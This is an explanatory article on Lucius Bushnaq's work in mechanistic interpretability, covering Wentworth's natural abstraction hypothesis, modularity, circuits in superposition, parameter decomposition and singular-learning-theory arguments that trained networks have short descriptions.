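# Lucius Bushnaq's views on natural abstractions, modularity and ambitious interpretability

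## Bushnaq's background and Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis

Lucius Bushnaq is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out which algorithms it runs. He holds that trained networks contain simple, largely separable mechanisms that researchers can find. He also hopes that understanding these mechanisms could provide the foundation for a science of minds that efforts to align AI with human intentions could build on. Much of this outlook goes back to John Wentworth, an independent researcher in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals, agency and abstraction are in any mind. Wentworth is best known for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that the world has simple summaries that many different minds come to use as concepts.

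Bushnaq has a PhD in physics. He entered AI safety through the 2022 round of the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams take on a research project. Two years later, he wrote that he might well have stayed out of the field without it. Wentworth mentored his team, which studied modularity, the tendency of evolved and trained systems to divide into parts that exchange much more information internally than with one another. According to *Selection Theorems*, the team's series of posts on the project, the work continued after the camp with money from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

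Bushnaq then joined the interpretability team at Apollo Research, which launched in May 2023 and also tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. By his own account, the camp project more or less continued there. It fed into a method for splitting up the numbers that define a network, which he developed with Apollo co-founder Lee Sharkey and others. Sharkey said on AXRP's episode 41 (2025) that the method merged his own dissatisfaction with existing tools with Bushnaq's thinking about how to decompose a network at all. Bushnaq announced the first version in January 2025, as an Apollo publication. The work then moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company that Sharkey also joined. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* describes the successor method of June 2025, and the company's website also includes the work on language models that Bushnaq announced in May 2026.

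### What there is to interpret

A very small network is enough to introduce the terms. Suppose someone wants to predict whether a kettle will soon give off steam, given two facts: whether there is water in it (x₁) and whether it is switched on (x₂). Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. One neuron between input and output will do:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), and the prediction is y = v × h.

The four numbers w₁, w₂, b and v are the network's weights, which stay the same whatever the input. (Strictly, b is a "bias", but people usually count it among the weights.) The value h is an activation, which changes with the input.

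A loss function measures how badly the network does. Here it could be the squared difference between prediction and truth, averaged over the four possible cases. Suppose the network starts with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, b = 0 and v = 1. It ignores the switch and predicts steam whenever there is water, so it is wrong only when the kettle is full but off, and its loss is 1/4. Training repeatedly works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The first step lowers w₁, b and v, since all three contributed to the wrong prediction. The prediction for a full kettle that is on then falls slightly below 1, so the second step begins to raise w₂. Training stops once it reaches weights that give the right predictions, for instance w₁ = w₂ = 1, b = −1 and v = 1, where the loss is zero.

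Someone who knows nothing about kettles could work out from those last four numbers, with a little arithmetic, that the neuron stays at zero unless both inputs are 1, so the network computes "and". This is a small example of mechanistic interpretability. The algorithm is distinct from the list of numbers, because doubling w₁, w₂ and b and halving v leaves every prediction the same.

Large language models have billions of weights, and no engineer chose any of them. *The Story So Far*, an introduction to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the models as "grown, not built". Anyone with access to the computer can read every weight and activation, but the numbers come without an explanation. The loss is little help, because it only measures how well a network performs.

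Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation to aim for. Ambitious interpretability aims for a full and faithful one. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, though its author concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of "full". The author compares less ambitious work to debugging a program with print statements, which give a few clues at a time, and ambitious interpretability to using a proper debugger.

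Others want tools that are useful for a particular task. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim and would measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for some safety goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's Neel Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested, where simple steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's activations) worked better than more complicated methods. A researcher can count that as a success without understanding the rest of the model. Bushnaq's work is on the ambitious side.

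### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A network that predicts the world well must somehow track what goes on in it, so one might hope to learn something about its insides by studying the world first. Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in this spirit in 2021. The entry *Natural Abstraction* on LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion takes place, reproduces his statement of it, which breaks into three claims:

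1. The world abstracts well. For most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, meaning that it takes far fewer numbers to write down.
2. These low-dimensional summaries are the objects and concepts that people ordinarily use.
3. A wide variety of minds, built in different ways, will learn to use approximately the same ones.

A litre of water in a kettle contains some 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, each with its own position and velocity. Someone on the other side of the kitchen who wants to know whether she can make tea, or whether the window will steam up, needs little more than the temperature and the amount of water. Wentworth expects this to be typical mainly because of chaos. Molecules collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about where they were before, until all that can still be known about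 the starting arrangement is the quantities that collisions conserve, such as the total energy. Only a few quantities therefore last long enough to influence distant things.

The second claim is plausible here too, since "hot" and "full" are ordinary kitchen words. The third claim implies that a robot trained only to pour tea should end up tracking temperature and volume as well, even if nobody taught it those words.

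Wentworth's third claim is that the concepts available to minds form a roughly discrete set. A mind may use the concept of a tree or do without it, but there is no continuous range of similar concepts to choose from instead. In his view, the world determines which concepts are available and a mind's needs and values influence which of them it uses, so minds need not share all their concepts. People on an equatorial island may never need a concept of snow, and an alien who cares about nothing on Earth won't use the concept of a tree. This matters for alignment because people's values concern things like trees and other people, and it would be much easier to tell an AI about these if its concepts came from the same set as ours.

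Wentworth regarded the first two claims as empirical, and thought the third would need theorems as well as experiments. He began testing the first in April 2021 with a large random network of variables, each depending linearly on its neighbours plus some noise. He computed what two far-apart regions of 110 variables had in common, and found between three and ten dimensions, depending on how one counts. This gives some support to the first claim, that the world abstracts well, at least for a very simple kind of world. It doesn't test the second claim, because people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

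### Natural latents

"The information that matters far away" is still a loose phrase. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later proposed the natural latent as a more precise candidate for what a natural concept is. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what people do observe. For a system divided into parts X₁, …, Xₙ, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

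The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for whatever they have in common. In symbols, P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which means that if any one part is left out, the others still determine Λ.

For example, the parts could be spoonfuls of water from well-separated places in the kettle, and Λ could be the temperature. Mediation holds because, once you know the temperature, studying the molecules in one spoonful doesn't further help you guess the motions of those in another. Redundancy holds because you can lose any one spoonful and still measure the temperature from the others. The exact velocity of one molecule fails the redundancy condition, because you can't recover it if you lose the spoonful containing that molecule. In practice both conditions hold only approximately, and the definition allows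 for small errors in each.

The two conditions matter because together they make different people's variables agree. Suppose Alice has a variable that satisfies redundancy and Bob has one that satisfies mediation, for the same parts. Once Bob's variable is fixed, the parts are independent, so none of them gives any information about the others. Alice can work out her variable without the first part, so it can't depend on that part. The same is true of every other part, so her variable is constant once Bob's is fixed. Anyone who knows Bob's variable can therefore calculate Alice's.

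If both variables meet both conditions, the same argument also works in the other direction, so the two carry exactly the same information. Alice may use Celsius and Bob his own scale, but any reading on one scale can be converted to the other. This makes the third claim of the hypothesis, convergence, precise, but only for variables that meet the conditions. Showing that human concepts or the variables inside a trained network meet them requires a different kind of evidence.

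### Selection theorems

The argument about Alice and Bob starts from variables that two minds already have and does not explain why a mind would end up organised around such variables. Wentworth wanted to explain this with selection theorems, which state what structures an optimising process, such as evolution or the training of a network, tends to produce.

Wentworth said on AXRP's episode 15 in 2022 that his motive came from biology and finance. Biologists talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as if it gathered information and pursued goals. It swims towards sugar by tracking whether the concentration is rising, and when it is not, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Yet the biologists' models are big systems of equations for interacting molecules, and nothing in them is labelled "goal" or "model of the world". Wentworth saw the same gap between descriptions of neural networks,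 and wanted mathematics that would lead from the low-level description to the high-level one.

Economics and decision theory already had the coherence theorems, which looked like a start. Under their assumptions, an agent that nobody can drain of money through a series of trades must behave as though it maximised the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Financial markets are extremely hard to exploit, so Wentworth looked for a market's utility function, but in general markets don't have one. For example, a market's traders might together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later 150 of each. The market may then be willing to swap the shares one for one or two for one, depending on the trades made in between, because different sequences of trades leave the wealth with people who have different preferences. The theorems rely on the assumption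 that an agent's preferences don't depend on how it reached its current holdings. Wentworth concluded that the theory of ideal agents should be corrected using evidence from real ones.

Bushnaq pointed out another limit of coherence theorems in a forum discussion, which is that they treat an agent as a black box. They concern whether its choices fit a utility function and have no terms for describing the algorithms that produce those choices. A selection theorem about internal structure would go further. Wentworth's favourite candidate was modularity, which appears consistently in living things and which researchers had begun to find in neural networks. He wanted to know when and why selection produces it. In 2022 he also thought that the field lacked a good definition of modularity, and that a theorem built on a poor one would require many assumptions and prove very little. Bushnaq's camp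 team took on this problem.

On AXRP, Wentworth distinguished modularity from natural abstraction. The two are easy to confuse because both concern things that interact strongly among themselves and weakly with everything else. He uses "abstraction" mostly for the structure of the world, and "modularity" for the internal structure of a system that selection has shaped. Defining them separately makes it a substantial claim that a trained network's internal divisions will tend to follow the natural divisions of what it models.

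In 2025 Bushnaq still described his research as "somewhat close in kind" to Wentworth's, though their methods differ a good deal. Wentworth wants to work out the core of a theory of agency before applying it in practice. Bushnaq takes apart existing networks because he thinks that is the best available way to arrive at a science of minds.

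## Modularity: from clusters of neurons to mechanisms that share neurons

Bushnaq's camp team started from the odd fact that when researchers evolve small networks on computers, by mutation and selection, everything usually ends up connected to everything else, whereas bodies have separate organs such as hearts and livers. Large networks trained by modern methods also have some modular structure. Biologists have theories about why some systems become modular and others don't, but no consensus, according to LessWrong's *Modularity* entry.

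One possible cause of modularity is pressure to limit connections. A system that can have only a few links has to keep the most necessary ones, and some things in the world depend on each other more than others do. Bushnaq considered this effect practically confirmed, but he doubted that it was the only cause. Some simulated networks are modular even though they have no penalty for long connections.

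The other main candidate is modularly varying goals. Temperature and terrain can change independently, so an animal with one part for keeping warm and another for moving about can adapt to a colder climate by changing only the first. If that part contains a tenth of everything evolution can adjust, evolution has a tenth as many dimensions to search. Kashtan and Alon reported evidence for this in 2005. They evolved tiny networks to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image, and switched the goal every few rounds between "left and right" and "left or right". The networks developed one module for each half, plus a small final part that combined the two answers.

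The camp team tried to replicate this with a slightly different selection procedure and got tangled networks, whether or not the goal varied. The team came to suspect that switching repeatedly between the same two goals can favour a tangled network tuned to that one switch. A 2013 experiment on the same task produced modules by limiting the number of connections, and the modular networks then adapted faster when the goal changed. So modules may help networks adapt to changing goals even if something else has to create the modules.

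### Measuring the flow of information

All this requires a way to measure modularity. The usual one was the Q score, which is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share that random wiring would put there. The team used it for lack of anything better, but complained that it measures wiring rather than the flow of information, which is what matters. For example, two strong connections can cancel each other out, and a neuron that never activates can still have large weights.

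Mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another, is a poor replacement because it can be high between two parts of a network that exchange no information. Suppose a network counts the ducks in a picture and, in a separate part, the shadows. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts have high mutual information even though neither part sends the other anything.

The team therefore proposed to intervene. To find out how much part B tells part C, the experimenter forces B to take various values, as often as they normally occur but regardless of the input, and watches C:

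I(B:C) = Σ P(b) × P(c | do(B = b)) × log₂[P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c)]

The sum runs over all values b and c, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed.

The two measures differ when, for example, B and C both copy a fair coin toss A. The ordinary mutual information between B and C is 1 bit, since knowing either one tells you the other. But forcing B to be heads doesn't affect C, which is still heads half the time, so the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the interventional measure is 0. If C copies B instead, forcing B to be heads makes C heads with certainty. The fraction is then 1 ÷ ½ = 2, and both measures give 1 bit.

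The team had no proof that its measure was right in general, and the measure misses a dependence in the following case, which is not in the team's posts. Let A and B be independent fair coins, and let C be A XOR B, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. If the experimenter sets B to either value, C is still 1 half the time, so the measure gives 0, even though flipping B always flips C. One repair is to hold A fixed, toss a fresh coin for B, and measure how much information C then gives about B. The result is 1 bit here, and it is still 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

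A different doubt, about the team's practice of sorting whole neurons into modules, had more influence on Bushnaq's later work. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and a neuron that does two jobs doesn't belong in either module. After a suggestion from Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, the team considered building modules out of directions in the space of activations instead. A direction is a fixed combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and many directions can use the same neuron.

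### Many small networks inside a large one

Networks can store more variables than they have neurons by letting the variables share neurons, which researchers call superposition. In October 2024, Bushnaq first tried to work out whether whole mechanisms can share neurons too, but he was wrong about how errors grow over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), written with Linda Linsefors, corrected the mistake.

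The corrected construction packs T small networks, each with d neurons per layer, into a large one with D neurons per layer, where D is too small for each small network to have its own neurons. It copies every small neuron onto several large ones and arranges the copies so that two neurons from different small networks never share more than one large neuron. Averaging a small neuron's copies recovers its value, but if it has five copies and a neuron from another network is using one of them, the average is off by at most a fifth of the other neuron's value.

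This only works if few of the small networks run at the same time. The idle ones must also ignore small disturbances. Otherwise signals leak from the running networks into the idle ones, whose activity leaks back as noise in the next layer. If at most z networks run at once, the number that fit is roughly

T ≈ D² / (z²d²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. D² is the number of weights in a layer of the large network and d² the number in a layer of a small one, so the small networks can't have more weights between them than the large one does. With D = 1,000, d = 4 and z = 1, the formula gives 62,500 small networks. Without sharing, only 250 would fit.

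In practice the gain was much smaller. *Rotations in Superposition*, published in December 2025, describes such a network with weights set by hand. Each small network rotated a two-dimensional vector once per layer if its "on" switch was set. At these same sizes, the researchers already had trouble fitting in 500 small networks before noise swamped the computation. One of them later wrote in the comments that the construction works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. At this size that means fewer than 250 small networks, which would have fitted without sharing any neurons.

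Bushnaq's early decompositions of models like GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, rarely found more elementary pieces than there were neurons in a layer. He saw this as a possible advantage because, if it holds more widely, there are far fewer mechanisms to interpret than the theoretical limit allows.

A hand-built network can show that separable mechanisms can share neurons, but training may produce a different solution. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a small network trained to compute "and" for many pairs of inputs. Every neuron in the trained network helped compute every output, whereas an earlier theoretical solution used only a few neurons for each output.

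### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

If mechanisms share neurons, a researcher might start by looking for features, the variables that the mechanisms read and write. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Bushnaq gives an example of a model for which no such dictionary would be right.

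The model has 1,000 features for animals, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional part of its activations. The 50 dimensions represent attributes such as size, furriness and length of tail, so each animal is a particular setting of the 50 attributes. Some mechanisms use the animal features, for instance to look up a fact about elephants, while others use the attributes, for instance to predict that a furry animal in the room will bother people with allergies.

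When the text mentions an elephant, the activations equal one unit of "elephant", and they also equal a weighted sum of the 50 attributes. Each description is complete, so adding them together gives twice the true activations, and a researcher who wants a dictionary has to choose between them. If she chooses animals, the elephant mechanism has a single input, but the allergy mechanism has about 1,000, one for each animal, weighted by how furry it is. If she chooses attributes, the allergy mechanism looks simple, but the elephant mechanism has 50 inputs. If she includes all 1,050 entries at half strength, both mechanisms look messy. The elephant mechanism, for example, would get half its input from "elephant" and half from the attributes.

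Several commenters objected that this model has no real "elephant". It can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes, so it couldn't distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant without a trunk from a rabbit with the same attributes. They thought the attributes were the true units and "elephant" was just a name for a common combination.

Bushnaq replied that one can call the attributes the basic units, but some combinations of them still have their own mechanisms, which are very hard to recognise in a diagram drawn in terms of attributes. He also thought the example didn't depend on this detail. He expected the same problem if the animals occupied 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 for arbitrary labels, though he wanted to check this. His reply works if a feature is whatever the network's mechanisms read, which is how he uses the word, but the commenters had a stricter idea of what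 it takes to have a concept. The example is hypothetical, and how often real models are built like this is an empirical question.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), by Bilal Chughtai and Bushnaq, makes the general argument that studying activations in isolation is likely to turn up features that help describe the activations' statistics but may differ from the features the model computes with. A commenter said that the argument wasn't conclusive, and got a reply agreeing and pointing to the "may" in the title. Bushnaq proposed looking for the mechanisms in the weights first, and then seeing which directions they read from and write to.

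### Splitting up the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this proposal into a method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and splits the list into a sum of components, which must meet three demands:

- Faithful: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimal: as few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
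- Simple: each involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity are all necessary. Without faithfulness, the components could describe a different network with the same outputs. Without minimality, each weight could be its own component, and without simplicity, the whole network could be a single component. A component can span several neurons and layers, so the method can handle mechanisms that share neurons. The researchers tested it on three toy networks with known mechanisms, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons, and recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

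The method needed too much computing power for larger networks, and its results depended heavily on its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical. This version splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents matter for a given input. Training removes random amounts of the others and penalises any change in the output.

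Random removal can miss the combinations of pieces whose removal does the most damage, so the adversarial version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) searches for them. If two pieces cancel each other on some input, removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output, so the stricter test counts both as important. The test also rules out decompositions with a separate piece for every training example, because those pieces would interfere with one another when several were left switched on. A further penalty discourages pieces that are active on many inputs, to separate functions that would otherwise end up in the same piece.

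### The first decomposed language model

Bushnaq's group applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces they allowed for. On average, 205 of the pieces used, about 2 per cent, mattered at any one position in a text. The pieces often had recognisable functions, such as responding to the start of an emoticon. Many pieces in the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, spanned several of the units that engineers divide those layers into.

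This is evidence for modularity, but the method also assumes some modularity. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and they concede that one must first accept that larger networks have such mechanisms. The procedure will return pieces for any network, so the better evidence is how few pieces the model needs to process a text and how well it works without the rest.

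The results on the second point are mixed. With every piece switched on, the reconstructed model predicts text as well as the original did after 82 per cent of its training. With only the pieces that are supposed to matter switched on, the figure falls to between 8 and 12 per cent.

A small circuit can easily mislead, as one example shows. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers found six pieces that by themselves raise this to 0.895, and their roles seem easy to explain. Some carry forward the information that "princess" is female, while others respond to "lost" by predicting a pronoun. But when an adversary chose which of the remaining pieces to leave partly on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that held up much better, at 0.443, needed 150 pieces, and the researchers did not try to understand all of it.

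The decomposition as a whole has a similar weakness. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that 20 steps of adversarial search produce a divergence of 0.83 between the outputs of the original and the altered model, and 320 steps produce a divergence of 40. Identical outputs would have a divergence of 0. The researchers want more robustness than this, but they don't know how much is enough. They don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit random noise in parts that really are unused.

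The method also may not find the same pieces each time. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites a comparison by Bushnaq's group of full decompositions of this model that started from different random numbers. The best-matching pieces scored about 0.5 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. This is evidence against the method having found the network's one true set of parts, though some of the disagreement may have harmless causes. Two decompositions that Vigouroux and Sharkey ran themselves agreed strongly, but these covered only the pieces that the model needs for two short lines of code.

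The main alternatives to parameter decomposition are transcoders, which replace a layer's computation with a wider, sparser one that is easier to interpret. With each method trained in its usual way, parameter decomposition stayed closer to the original model for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same training objective, but parameter decomposition still did better on tests it had not been trained for. It also used about the same number of pieces when the researchers allowed it up to four times as many, whereas transcoders split their features into ever narrower ones.

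*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges the move away from neurons. It repeats a case study that others had done with transcoders and gets similar results with ordinary neurons. If neurons are good enough for tracing many behaviours, the 2022 worry about them matters less in practice. But the princess example is a reason for caution, because a small circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still omit most of the computation behind it.

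### Changing a model through its parts

If the pieces are real mechanisms, changing one should have predictable effects. Bushnaq's group rewrote a single piece by hand so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, with fairly small side effects. However, LoRA, a standard technique that trains small additions to the weights, did better when given 947 examples. The researchers also admitted picking a task that suited their method.

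In *Exploration*, a June 2026 post, Bushnaq tried to make the same model forget German by adjusting a single number, the strength of one piece that seemed to respond to German. Training on four German tokens (words or parts of words) was enough to reduce the model to guessing at German while barely harming its English, whereas LoRA needed 32 tokens. He called the comparison "cheating" in a sense, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text.

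The more interesting result came about because he told the AI agent running the experiment to preserve English but forgot to mention other languages. LoRA usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well, and so did an earlier version of his method that adjusted 16 pieces. Most of those pieces were labelled as relating to foreign languages in general. He then adjusted only the piece labelled as German, which spared French and Spanish but still damaged Italian. On inspection, that piece was not purely German. A LoRA confined to the same weight matrix did not spare the other languages, so the benefit did not come only from choosing the right matrix.

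A commenter asked whether a sparse autoencoder could have done the same. Bushnaq answered that a fair comparison would be hard to set up, because an autoencoder's directions describe activations and there is no obvious way to turn them into changes to the weights. The experiment is therefore evidence that the pieces are useful, but it doesn't show that older tools would have failed.

Vigouroux and Sharkey were able to work with a larger model by decomposing only what it uses for chosen inputs. In a 12-layer model, they found the pieces that complete two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". When they swapped what two pairs of these pieces write, the model completed each line with the other's abbreviation, and its predictions for most other text hardly changed. The method had not been trained to make such swaps possible, so this is a stronger test than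 removing pieces. But the test covers only short, memorised phrases. Networks also sometimes have several mechanisms for the same task, and a decomposition that needs only one of them to reproduce the output may leave out the others. Neither the full nor the targeted method has solved this yet.

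## Why he expects a trained network to have a short description

Bushnaq expected to find simple mechanisms in networks before he had published any method for finding them. In September 2023 he held a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had posted a long critique of interpretability the month before. Bushnaq's case there started from the fact that networks work on data they have never seen:

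1. Neural networks generalise, meaning that they keep making good predictions on new data, even when they have more parameters (weights) than there were examples to learn from.
2. A fit to data that generalises must be simple.
3. So the algorithm inside the network has a description shorter than the list of weights.
4. That description can take the form of an algorithm that runs step by step, with parts that people can understand one at a time.

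He called the last step a leap of faith. He stressed that the description would match everything the network does, not just summarize it roughly, and would still be simpler.

A model can fit its data exactly and still predict badly. Suppose a kettle starts at room temperature and warms by 10 degrees a minute. Someone records how far it is above room temperature at the start and after one, two and three minutes, but writes the last reading as 40 instead of 30. After five minutes the kettle will be 50 degrees above room temperature. A cubic polynomial has four parameters, so it can pass exactly through all four readings, but it predicts 150 degrees. The best straight line has only two parameters and misses every reading slightly, but it predicts 63.

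Bushnaq argued that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, must be a much simpler function than its size suggests, because it does well on new text. A polynomial with that many parameters, fitted to internet text, would do horribly on new text. It would in effect be a lookup table, with every parameter used up on storing the data.

GPT-3 doesn't quite fit the first step, because it was trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than its number of parameters. But it still has too many parameters for ordinary statistics to explain its success, which is all the argument requires.

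### Counting the parameters that matter

The standard statistical tool here is the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its complexity. For d parameters and n data points, it adds a penalty of (d/2) log n nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This penalty estimates the total loss a learner incurs because it has to find the right parameters as it goes along. Taken at face value, the formula gives GPT-3 a penalty of nearly 8 nats per token of training text, while guessing at random among its roughly 50,000 possible tokens would give a loss of only about 11 nats per token.

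Bushnaq traced the failure to the derivation's assumption that every setting of the parameters gives a different function. That is false for neural networks. In the kettle network described earlier, doubling w₁, w₂ and b and halving v left every prediction the same.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, does not need this assumption. It replaces d/2 with a number λ, the learning coefficient, so the penalty becomes λ log n. λ is defined by the share of all possible weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this share shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ. If λ is small, many settings are almost as good as the best one, so finding one takes less information. With n data points, a learner can detect differences in loss of about 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n makes the share roughly n to the power −λ, and the negative logarithm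 of that is the penalty, λ log n.

For example, take two parameters and n = 1,000,000:

- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the minimum is a single point. The settings with a loss below ε fill a circle of radius √ε, and its area is proportional to ε. So λ is 1 and the penalty is log 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, the same as under the older formula.
- If the loss is w₁², any value of w₂ will do, so the minimum is a line. The good settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. So λ is 1/2 and the penalty is about 6.9 nats, while the older formula still gives 13.8.

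In the debate, Bushnaq described λ as counting such flat directions. A solution on a line has in effect one parameter fewer, and one on a plane has two fewer. This is a simplification. For example, the one-parameter loss w⁴ has a single minimum and no flat direction, but it is so shallow near zero that the share of good settings shrinks only like ε to the power 1/4. So λ is 1/4, whereas counting directions would give 1/2. Bushnaq put the relationship more carefully in the title of a 2024 post, *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*. The Hessian rank is the number of directions in which the loss curves like a parabola, and it bounds λ but doesn't determine its exact value.

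The kettle network has four parameters, so the older formula gives a penalty of 27.6 nats for a million data points. But the network computes "and" whenever b, w₁ + b and w₂ + b are all zero or less and (w₁ + w₂ + b) × v = 1. Only the last condition is an equation, so three of the four dimensions remain free. λ is therefore 1/2, which gives a penalty of only 6.9 nats.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, said in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that the doubling and halving would be a boring technicality if there were nothing more to it. He is interested in the fact that different regions of weight space have different symmetries, which reflect different ways of modelling the data. The kettle network's extra freedom, for instance, comes from the specific function it computes, "and".

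After n examples, where n is large, an ideal Bayesian learner's expected error on the next example is about λ/n above the best possible. Such a learner must therefore have a small λ if it predicts well after few examples. This result is the mathematical basis for Bushnaq's inference that networks that generalise well are simple.

### From weights to programs

Bushnaq wanted to connect a small λ, which is a fact about volumes of weight settings, to the length of programs. In February 2025 he posted a sketch of a proof, *Proof idea*, which he later said "contains many mistakes". The finished version, *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025), followed that September. It compared Bayesian learning on networks with Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that runs every possible program and relies more on those that have predicted well so far.

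Solomonoff induction favours simple programs even if every program of a given length starts with the same weight. There are 2²⁰ programs of 20 bits. If a job needs only 5 bits of code, the other 15 can be anything, so 2¹⁵ of those programs do the job, or 1 in 32. If a job needs 15 bits, only 2⁵ programs do it, or 1 in 32,768.

Weights can play the part of programs. Pick any weight setting w* that predicts well, and let C be the number of bits needed to locate it. More exactly, if a share 2^(−C) of all settings gives predictions within ε of those of w* on every possible input, then over N predictions

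total error of the learner ≤ C + Nε + total error of w*.

The proof relies on the learner averaging over all settings, so the probability it gives to the data is at least what this share contributes. If C is 1,000 bits, N is a million and ε is 0.0001, the learner does at most 1,100 bits worse than w* in total, or about a thousandth of a bit per prediction. Bushnaq measures complexity by volume, as does *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025), which uses the volume of models close to the process that generated the data.

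The result assumes Bayesian updating from a uniform prior over a bounded range of weights, and it is only useful if some choice of weights in that range predicts well. It doesn't need singular learning theory's usual assumption that all inputs come from the same distribution, so it still holds if a classifier trained on pictures of animals outdoors starts to receive pictures of animals indoors.

This generality has a price. Settings must now match w* on every possible input, whereas singular learning theory only asks for a good match on average over the training distribution. Fewer settings pass the stricter test, so C should be as large as the usual cost or larger. (The first version had this backwards, and the edited text of *From SLT to AIT* corrects it.)

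The bound also guarantees only so much about new kinds of data. It caps the total error but doesn't limit when the errors happen, and it applies to a learner that keeps updating. The learner in the example could lose 300 of its 1,100 bits outdoors and the other 800 on its first few thousand indoor pictures. A network with frozen weights can't learn from its mistakes indoors, so the cap doesn't hold for it, and good results outdoors don't settle how well it will do indoors. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in different ways, and so generalise differently.

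The link to programs is unfinished. Bushnaq guesses that whatever is simple for a network is also fairly simple for a program, because a program can simulate the network. He thinks the converse is probably false in general, since his definition of a network is broad enough to include polynomials. He tried to prove the converse for transformers that write out their reasoning. Transformers are the architecture behind most language models. In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, he explained where he got stuck. A short program leaves some neurons unused, and a very negative bias can keep these neurons from activating, so their other weights hardly matter. But the bias has to stay negative and the other weights have to stay small enough not to overcome it. The proof requires them to be completely free, like the 15 spare bits above.

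The claim that a trained network has a short description requires only the step from networks to programs. That is the step Bushnaq believes, but he hasn't proved it either.

### Does training find the simple solutions?

Real networks learn by gradient descent, the procedure used to train the kettle network, but none of these theorems is about it. Bushnaq thinks the procedure matters fairly little and that most of the preference for simplicity comes from the architecture, meaning how the neurons connect and what each one computes. In a good architecture, simple functions correspond to exponentially more weight settings than complicated ones, so many methods of gradual improvement will tend to reach simple functions. In *Proof idea* he described both gradient descent and genetic algorithms as a "bargain bin" approximation of Bayesian learning.

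There is decent evidence that architecture plays a role. Teney (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, concluded that gradient descent may help with generalisation but doesn't seem necessary. This conclusion rests partly on findings that gradient-free training methods produce good generalisation about as often as gradient descent, and that language models with random weights are already biased towards simple sequences. Fink (2026), in *Why AI works*, found an exponential bias towards simple functions in fully connected systems that repeatedly apply simple logical rules, which suggests that the effect isn't unique to neural networks.

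But a preference for simplicity does not always help. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney (2025) changed the function that each neuron applies to its input, such as the max(0, …) in the kettle network, and found tasks on which the usual bias is too strong.

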